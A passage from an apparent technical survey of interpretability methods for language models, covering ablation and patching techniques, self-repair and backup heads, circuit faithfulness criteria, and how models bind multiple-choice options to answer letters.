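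Researchers disagree on how well GPT-2 small performs the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the model preferred the right name 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Both figures compare only the two names, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts probably differed in some important way, and a claim that a model can or cannot do the task applies only to the sentences tested.

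*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) shows that the two main steps, copying a name and avoiding the repeated one, develop at different times. It found that Pythia models go through an early period in which they prefer the wrong name. At its lowest point, Pythia 160M chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, although its general ability to predict text was improving.

Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that copied the repeated name at this early stage of training. Replacing those heads' outputs at the decision token with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the margin by 0.80 in Pythia 160M. When they changed only the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved to the new name. A head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160M model gave that name less than 1% of its attention at this early stage. Copying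 the final weights of such a head into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the later improvement across three model sizes.

They also patched the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with states from another sentence. This raised the margin from −0.75 to +0.20 in the early 160M model and lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 in the fully trained model. Random vectors of the same length gave almost the same margins (+0.17 and −0.34). The margin therefore changed because patching destroyed the original state, and the information in the replacement contributed little.

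## Testing a located site by ablation and control patches

A patch removes one state and inserts another, and either change can move the margin. In Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, the removal caused most of the shift. Researchers use ablation to measure the effect of removing a component, and control patches to check whether an effect depends on the particular state, component and position named in their claim.

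### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes everything the component writes. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other prompt. The new value is one the component produces on some input, but it carries information from that prompt, so researchers usually average the results over many donor prompts. Noising is resample ablation with the matched corrupted prompt as the donor.

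These methods can disturb the same component by very different amounts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on a common scale. For a replacement value v, the dose is

λ = (v − midpoint) / (half the difference between the two prompts' values)

The original value has a dose of +1 and the opposite prompt's value a dose of −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 when the answer is "Mary" and 3 when it is "John", so the midpoint is 5 and half the difference is 2. On a "Mary" prompt, the replacements have these doses:

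| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from another "Mary" prompt | 7 | +1 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 5 | 0 |
| Activation from a "John" prompt | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 |

Zeroing this neuron pushes the model further towards "John" than either prompt would. Two studies could therefore ablate the same neuron, report different effects and both be correct.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones. They used mean ablation instead, which made the choice of reference sentences important. Every sentence in the two-name task repeats a name, so averaging a head's output over those sentences could preserve a repetition signal that the model needs for the answer. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repetition. They also computed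 a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

### Removing the heads that write the name

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, even though they have the largest direct effects in favour of the right name.

Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model to find out why. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right name's score now contributed the most. The heads that normally lower that score lowered it less, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. They chose eight of the newly important heads, using a cutoff that they call arbitrary, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like Name Movers. Two copied both names about equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one attended to the repeated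 name's second mention and lowered its score.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three Name Movers changed the original margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the Name Movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

One method looks for backup heads by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Mover heads removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. A head that does nothing until another fails looks the same as an irrelevant head in the intact model, so ablating heads one at a time in that model will not reveal it.

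### How much of the loss later layers restore

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

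Part of the compensation came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token. They lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the margin and later components compensate for 70% of its loss. Removing the head lowers the margin by only

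2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6

A researcher who measured the head's importance by ablation would report less than a third of its direct contribution. The same 0.6 can come from two different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Head | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Erasure, intact | +2 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Erasure, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

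The intact model gets the full benefit of a head that has a backup, but under erasure a later component cancels most of what the head writes whenever the head is present. Both can produce the same drop in the margin when the head is ablated, but the later component's direct effect in the intact run distinguishes them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much models compensate for the ablation of individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved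 the prediction.

Some of this repair requires no backup component. Removing a head often shrinks the final residual stream, and the normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With r as the old divisor divided by the new one, their formula is

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and r is 1.02, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds 0.30 while removing the head subtracts 0.51. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat this as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on about 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

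Rescaling from normalisation changes a margin less than a large raw logit, since a 2% increase adds only 0.07 to a margin of 3.5. This may partly explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured a margin, attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation.

### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components respond to the original signal all along. In their account, a component's contribution to the margin follows a straight line:

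contribution = own effect + γλ

λ is the dose given to the earlier component, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight", which contributes more as the earlier signal weakens.

They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the margin. They changed the activations of these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded. The slope of the response was reliably different from zero in 68 cases, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ fairly well. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 under the largest disturbance. On the two-name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that their intervention could reach fitted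 the pattern, all as counterweights.

The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components, since Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The formula also allows a head to look like a dormant backup without being one. A head with an own effect of +1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in the intact model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +2 at a dose of −1. An ordinary ablation would make this head appear to switch on, although it had responded to the signal throughout. Distinguishing it from a dormant backup requires testing several doses to see whether the response is gradual or starts only after a threshold.

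Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, in Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. The paper then removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed copying less, but the backup heads no longer compensated. The backup heads must therefore have responded to something other than the loss of that direct input.

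Even in ordinary runs, each layer may partly reverse the previous layer's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. The reversal grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, so ablating one layer also removes part of the next layer's correction. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

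### Parallel routes to the same fact

Ablating a single site can also miss an alternative route. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* describes a search for such routes on 2,000 facts in each of two models. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The experimenters passed the state for "Angela Merkel" through a few layers and gave the skipped layers states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were not needed. They repeated this until they could skip no more layers.

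The shortest routes ended early, at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different route for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These routes ended around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the experimenters could join the start of one route to the end of the other. Their search did not try every combination of layers, so there may be more routes.

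An ablation that leaves the answer intact therefore does not show that the model ignores the ablated site. Conversely, a successful denoising patch may restore the answer through a route the model does not normally use. The paper acknowledges that the deeper routes may play no part in an ordinary run and could be remnants of training.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because components can stand in for one another, researchers also test them as a set. Let M be the whole model and C the proposed circuit, and let F be the average margin when everything outside a set is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

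- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). The circuit and the model should suffer equally from the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that F(C without K) and F(C without K and v) clearly differ.

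If a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough, a circuit that lists only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly through the other route. Listing both routes makes the circuit complete. Each component then passes the minimality test, because it becomes essential once the other route is removed.

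For the two-name task, the circuit's margin was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the margin by as little as 1% of the original. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit's margin stayed close to the model's. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the difference between the two margins. The difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit failed its hardest test of completeness. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

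A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name was closer to the model on faithfulness, differing by only 0.1. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, because it had no heads to replace its Name Movers. Faithfulness alone would have favoured this less complete circuit. In a related result, Gong and colleagues started from an incomplete circuit and added the heads their method ranked highest, which reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

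### How the choice of ablation changes the score

All three criteria depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues re-tested published circuits and found that faithfulness scores changed considerably with details that papers often treat as minor, such as whether the replacement activation was an average or came from another prompt, and whether the test removed whole components or only the connections between them. They argue that a score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

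For example, if the replacement values preserve the fact that a name occurs twice, a circuit with no heads to detect repetition may still pass. If they remove it, the circuit has to detect the repetition itself. A test that ablates only whole heads keeps every connection among the circuit's heads, including those that the proposed explanation leaves out. Two faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the ablation, the prompts and the unit of removal are the same.

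Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes these choices. Components outside the circuit receive their values from the matched changed prompt, and the score, which has the same form as recovery, is

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the margin with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model, and a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the answer.

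Methods for finding circuits usually rank components, and where to cut off the ranking is arbitrary. The benchmark therefore calculates f for circuits of several sizes and combines the results in two ways. The area under the curve of f is larger when small circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model, so lower is better. If f is 1.3 at some size, the first measure improves, but the extra 0.3 counts as an error in the second. The second measure is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check the ranking directly.

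### Control patches

A claim such as "this head carries the choice to the decision token" predicts the results of several patches besides the main one.

| Control | Result if the claim is right | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt with the same answer | The margin hardly changes | Any unfamiliar state would disrupt the choice |
| Shuffled donors, assigned to prompts at random | Recovery falls to what chance matches would give | The effect does not depend on the donor's answer |
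| Random heads from the same layers | Little effect | Any heads at that depth would do |
| The right state at a wrong position | Little effect | The size of the change matters more than its place |
| Held-out prompts | The effect remains | The site won the search by luck |

A donor with the same answer must also have the same value of the variable the site is supposed to carry. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small mostly signal the position of the repeated name, so a sentence with the same correct name in a different place would be a poor control for them. The wrong-position test is informative only at layers where other positions can still affect the answer.

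A located site needs testing on held-out prompts because the search covers many sites. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, random variation would still make the largest measured effect about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A researcher who reports that head's score from the prompts used in the search will overstate its importance.

Random heads are a stricter control when removing them affects the output about as much as removing the heads being tested. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth and in effect on the output when removed. When they removed one of these sets instead of the Name Movers, their method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

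Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses several controls together. Prompts gave examples of three-token patterns in which the last token repeated the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), followed by the first two tokens of a new pattern to complete. Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 99% of the time after ten examples but 1% of the time with none. Patching the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none raised accuracy on the ABA rule to 56%.

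Patching random heads from outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%. Patching only the heads that retrieve the final token gave 18%, so the donor run was not simply supplying a finished answer. Wessel also patched the same prompt from donors that followed opposite rules. The model completed the pattern with its first token after an ABA donor and its second after an ABB donor, and damage to the model could not easily produce both results.

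A further control tested whether the heads carry the rule by using a donor with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Wessel calls this a shuffled-token control, but unlike with the shuffled donors in the table, patching should still work if the heads carry the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that infer the rule into prompts with one example gave 83% accuracy on ABA patterns, whether or not the donor shared tokens with the recipient. Unrelated donors produced 69% of the effect of matched ones in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads in those models also carry token-specific information.

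In another experiment, Wessel averaged each of 29 heads' outputs over prompts with ten examples and summed the averages into a single vector. Wessel multiplied it by 25 and added it to the residual stream on held-out prompts with no examples. Accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. When Wessel zeroed the retrieval heads, the improvement shrank to 13%. These results are strong evidence that the vector's direction matters and that its effect runs through the retrieval heads. They are weaker evidence that the model normally follows the rule this way, since a signal multiplied by 25 may be far stronger than anything in an ordinary run.

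### When a patch activates a dormant route

Researchers sometimes replace only part of a state, such as a single direction that seems to represent the choice. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h is the original state and h′ the donor's. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model never uses. Their toy network has one input, x, and three neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 equal x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so it equals x. Neuron 1 carries information about x but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 has a connection but never carries anything.

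| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x = +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| x = −1, patched from x = +1 along neurons 1 and 2 equally | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The patch produces exactly the donor's output, although neuron 3 alone determines the output in normal runs. Because the direction combines neurons 1 and 2, the difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs also moves neuron 2 to a value it never normally takes. Replacing both neurons in full leaves the output at −1. It is therefore a warning sign when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component.

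Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They found a direction inside an MLP that shifted the model's choice, although patching the whole MLP had little effect on that choice. Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the residual stream eliminated most of the direction's effect. They also found directions in the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs that did carry the position signal, so they did not reject the method altogether.

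Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because a model can spread one variable over many neurons, so a good explanation may involve a direction with disconnected or dormant parts. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Anyone can check the arithmetic in the toy example, but researchers disagree about when a similar result in a real model should discredit an explanation. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark offers some evidence in favour of learned directions. In it, distributed alignment search, the method Wu and colleagues defended, was the best at finding directions whose patches changed the answer as predicted on held-out prompts. However, a dormant route could also give consistent results on new prompts of the same kind. To test for one, a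 researcher can patch the whole component and check whether the patched values ever occur in ordinary runs.

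## Multiple-choice answers: selecting an option and emitting its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to pick the right option and match it to its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. Suppose the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue and D. pink. A model could settle on "yellow" and still output "C". So if a patch at the decision token changes the letter, it may have changed which option the model picks, or only which letter the model gives for that option.

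Some models can pick an option without being able to name its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's language model, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They scored each model both by the letter it preferred and by the option text it preferred. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% by text but only 26% by letter, about the same as guessing. They then gave the models questions that needed no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones had learned to answer with a letter but not which one, since they divided their probability evenly among the four letters.

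Even models that can do the task may favor some options over others. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias shrinks as models grow, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces it in almost all the models tested. Tests of behavior alone often leave the cause unclear. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D in a test that put the right answer in each of the four positions, but the test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. Activation patching can separate these two causes if the prompts in a pair differ only in the letter or only in the position.

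### The heads that copy the letter in Chinchilla

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Lieberum and colleagues chose six MMLU subjects on which it did well and ended every prompt with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a bare letter. They estimated each component's direct effect by unembedding its output at the decision token and subtracting the mean over the four letters. The subtraction excludes components that only make the model more likely to answer with a letter, regardless of which one. A set of 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

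When the two questions were sampled independently, copying the outputs of all 45 components from one run into the other recovered most of the model's accuracy on the donor question's letter. The questions shared only their format, so the patch must have carried over the letter or its place in the list rather than the content of the answer.

The most closely studied heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the decision token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Of the other heads in the set, some attend about equally to all four letters, others mostly to one fixed letter, and others to the last few tokens of the prompt.

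Each letter comes before the text of its option, so the state at "C" cannot encode that option C is right if that depends on reading the option. This makes it unclear how a head could find the right letter. But the state can contain information about the earlier options, so a head could work by elimination. It could ignore every letter after the right option and favor whichever remaining letter has the most wrong options before it. If C is right, the head would ignore D and pick C, which has two wrong options before it, while B has one and A has none. Lieberum and colleagues think one head in layer 30 may do something like this.

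The correct letter heads seem to work differently. A head's attention to a letter depends on the dot product of its query q at the decision token and its key k at the letter. Lieberum and colleagues split each vector into its average over many prompts (q̄ and k̄) and the remainder (δq and δk):

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they cannot favor one. The term q̄ · δk would favor the right letter if the keys alone marked it. Only δq · δk distinguished the right letter from the others. The decision token must therefore already hold information about which option is right when these heads act, and the keys identify which letter belongs to that option.

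Path patching showed that the decision token gets this information through heads in layers 19 to 26, which Lieberum and colleagues call "content gatherers". These heads attend from the decision token to the last tokens of the right option's text. The most important, head 18 in layer 24, has little direct effect on the logits but a large effect on where the correct letter heads attend. The correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. This resembles the arrangement in GPT-2 small, where some heads bring a pointer to the decision token and later heads use it to copy a name.

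### When the labels are random letters

The pointer could encode a letter ("C") or a place in the list ("third option"). To find out which, Lieberum and colleagues first looked for a smaller space that contained what the heads used. Three dimensions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in the queries and keys, and the heads worked as well with these three as with the full vectors. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The number of dimensions doesn't distinguish letters from places, because any four equally distinct labels span three dimensions once their average is removed.

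They therefore changed the prompts to check whether the same three dimensions still worked. Replacing the line breaks with periods or semicolons, or dropping the opening sentence, made little difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, patching the heads' attention in the three-dimensional form recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log-probability of the right letter). The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter, so they separated the right letter from the others less sharply.

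Random labels should have worked about as well as A to D if the pointer encoded only a place in the list, and hardly at all if it encoded only letters. The result suggests that it encodes a mixture of the two, perhaps because lists labeled A to D are much more common in training data. A test with the numbers 1 to 4 was inconclusive because Chinchilla did badly on those prompts even without a patch.

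Patching the 45 components one at a time gave less consistent results. Each component's effect varied greatly between questions, and almost all of them had a negative effect when the right answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspected that backup components might be distorting the effects of single patches.

### Moving the right answer from A to B

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three smaller models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and Olmo 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. They also wrote the questions about corn and other objects described above, which test only symbol binding. The prompt states the object's color, and the wrong options are random picks from ten colors. Every model named the color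 correctly whenever it could answer in words, so any error on the lettered version comes from the multiple-choice format.

This task also shows when a model learns symbol binding during training. Checkpoints of the Olmo 7B base model went from near chance to near-perfect accuracy between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while their scores on harder questions were still poor. The gap between the right letter's logit and the others kept growing long afterwards. A model can therefore rank the letters correctly while the margin is still small, and a patch that shifts the logits only slightly could flip its answer.

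For the main experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the right option at A and once with it at B. They copied the residual stream at the decision token from the B run into the A run, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching switched the preferred letter to B on the color questions only from layer 24 onward. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, though patching layers 22 and 23 had small effects. Patching the late layers must produce the full effect by construction, but the architecture does not determine that the change happens at layer 24.

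Patching components separately showed that the attention output at layer 24 carried most of the effect, and a breakdown by head on a subset of HellaSwag traced it to a single head. Most of the information that determines Olmo's choice apparently reaches the decision token in one step.

### Patching and the logit lens on the same model

Wiegreffe and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Olmo's decision token, and it pointed to later layers.

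| Layer | Patching the decision token | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 | The preferred letter stays the same | No large rise for the right letter |
| 24 | The donor's letter wins, mainly through one head | The main rise has not yet come |
| 26–29 | The donor's letter still wins | Attention raises the right letter above the others, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29 |
| 31 | The donor's letter still wins | All logits rise, which leaves the probabilities unchanged |

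The choice appears at layers 26 to 29 with the logit lens alone, but at layer 24 with patching alone. These results are compatible because the decision token already holds the information that determines the letter at layer 24, and the model takes a few more layers to turn that information into a preference for the letter's token. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions when the lens finds no answer in earlier layers.

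The lens was better at showing what the later layers do. Applying it separately to the outputs of layer 29's attention heads and MLP showed that both raised the letters' logits, but only the attention heads favored the correct letter. The MLP raised all four by about the same amount. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed substantially to the letters' logits, and some of those heads favored particular letters.

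Worked examples in the prompt also changed the lens results. With three examples, the last three layers raised the chosen letter's score far above that of every other token in the vocabulary. Without examples, accuracy was similar, but these layers did not raise the letter this far, and the scores of all four letters temporarily dropped at layer 28. A sweep that measured the letter's probability would therefore give quite different results in the two cases, even if the model picked the same options.

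### Position first, letter later

With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the lens showed Olmo giving some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't labels in the prompt. At layer 29, it switched abruptly to the listed labels. Qwen switched similarly at layer 23 of 28. The patching results matched those from the lens. When Wiegreffe and colleagues copied states from prompts with unusual letters into ordinary ones, the new letter clearly dominated only from layer 29, five layers later than in the experiment that moved the answer from A to B.

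Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from prompts labeled A to D into prompts labeled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. The main effect was again at layer 29, although the lens did not show A to D as intermediate predictions on the numbered prompts. They suggest, as "one possible explanation", that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

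The table shows what each account predicts for a patch at layer 24. The prompt that receives the patch has options labeled A to D, and the correct answer is A.

| Donor prompt | If layer 24 holds a position | If layer 24 holds a label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels A to D, answer B | B | B |
| Labels Q, Z, R, X, answer Q | A | Q |
| Labels Q, Z, R, X, answer Z | B | Z |

The position and label accounts both predict B when the answer moves from A to B, but changing only the labels can distinguish them. The absence of a switch at layer 24 in that test favors the position account. However, the switch might also be absent because later layers fail to use a state from a prompt with strange labels, even if that state contains the label. The experiment with numbers makes this less likely, because numbered lists are common.

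A donor prompt whose answer is Z would be a stronger test. If the patched model answered B, which is not the right answer to either prompt, the patch must have carried over the position without the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report such a result, and they offer their explanation in a footnote about one model. The temporary preference for the letters A through D on prompts with unusual letters also leaves some doubt about what "position" means here, since Olmo might encode the second option in a form close to the letter B.

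### Looking up the letter from its place in the list

Mueller and colleagues included this stronger test in their benchmark. They hypothesize that a model first computes the correct option's position and then looks up the letter at that position. They changed both the correct option's position and the labels between the two prompts. For example, the recipient's options might be A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink, with the answer D, while the donor lists E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white, with the answer F. A patch that transfers only the position should make the model answer C, while one that transfers the letter should make it answer F, which is not in the recipient's list.

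They patched the whole residual stream and, separately, only a set of directions trained to carry the place or the letter. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets. The scores also include pairs in which only the place or only the labels changed.

| Model | Place, whole state | Place, trained directions | Letter, whole state | Letter, trained directions |
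|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 35 (99) | 86 (95) |

The high scores for place are the best evidence that these models use a pointer to an option separately from its letter. Sixteen trained directions were enough to move the pointer. On ARC-Easy's school science questions, where the model also has to know the answer, the best layers still reached 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama. Patching the whole state generally did worse because it moves the place and the letter together. The scores for the letter are less informative because patching the whole state at the decision token after the last layer necessarily transfers the letter, and the trained directions for the letter took up half of the residual stream.

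The scores show that a patch can control the place separately, but, as with the learned directions discussed earlier, the model may not normally compute its answer this way.

In Gemma, patches to the right option's place in the list worked in the middle layers at that option's letter, and in later layers at the decision token. The state at a letter can include the letter's place, but usually cannot include whether its option is right. The option's text may pick up the place from its letter, and the decision token may then copy the place from the text of the right option. If so, changing the place at the letter would change the place that eventually reaches the decision token.

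### Reading the winner before the answer begins

The patches in Olmo were all at the decision token, so they could not reveal a choice the model had made at an earlier token. Wong and colleagues looked at the tokens before the decision token in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and a version of the color task that replaces every noun with "this object", so that the models could not use their knowledge of bananas or corn.

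The states at the letters already differed between the two models. In Llama, they grouped mostly by position in the list, even after Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters. In Qwen, shuffling changed the groups substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's position in the list with its letter's position in the alphabet. Within each group, the states also differed according to whether the previous option was right. An elimination strategy like the one Lieberum and colleagues described would need this kind of information.

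Next, Wong and colleagues trained probes on ARC-Easy. One kind used the state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct, and it was more accurate at deeper layers. Without retraining, it picked the right option for every color question from layer 12 onward in Llama and from layer 20 onward in Qwen.

Another kind of probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. It could do this as early as the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in the late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

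Wong and colleagues tested whether these probes decode the winner's place in the list or its letter by running them on prompts with randomly reassigned letters. At the last line break, the probes could still decode the winner's place from the middle layers but could not decode its new letter from any layer. In the late layers at the end of the prompt, they could decode the letter but not the place. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models pick an option soon after reading the list and bind it to a letter just before answering.

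### Patching the options before the decision token

To test whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues patched the directions their probes had found. In one set of experiments, they restored the directions used by the four-way probe, one token at a time. Restoring them at the last line break or at "Answer" had a negligible effect. The effect grew at the colon and rose sharply at "(", the decision token.

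Their score has the same form as recovery but uses the logit of the clean answer instead of the margin. A patch that raises the logits of all four letters would therefore score well too. At "(", some scores exceeded 1.

In another set of experiments, they corrupted the prompt by swapping either the letters or the contents of the correct option and one other. They then patched the line breaks after those two options, replacing either the whole state or only the direction that marks an option as right or wrong. A clean state can go to the line with the same content (content-aligned) or the line with the same letter (symbol-aligned).

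| Patch | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-aligned, one direction | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Symbol-aligned, one direction | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Content-aligned, whole state | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Symbol-aligned, whole state | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Changing the single direction worked only when the patch followed the letter. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is coupled to the letter, perhaps to help later layers find it, but a simpler explanation doesn't require the direction to contain any information about letters. Suppose the direction only marks each option as right or wrong. The clean prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is right. After the letters are swapped, the prompt lists "(B) white" and "(A) grey". A content-aligned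 patch copies the mark from white's line to white's line, which is already marked right, so it should do nothing. A symbol-aligned patch copies that mark to the line labeled A, which changes grey from wrong to right, and it also changes white from right to wrong. The model should then answer A. The same holds when the contents are swapped instead.

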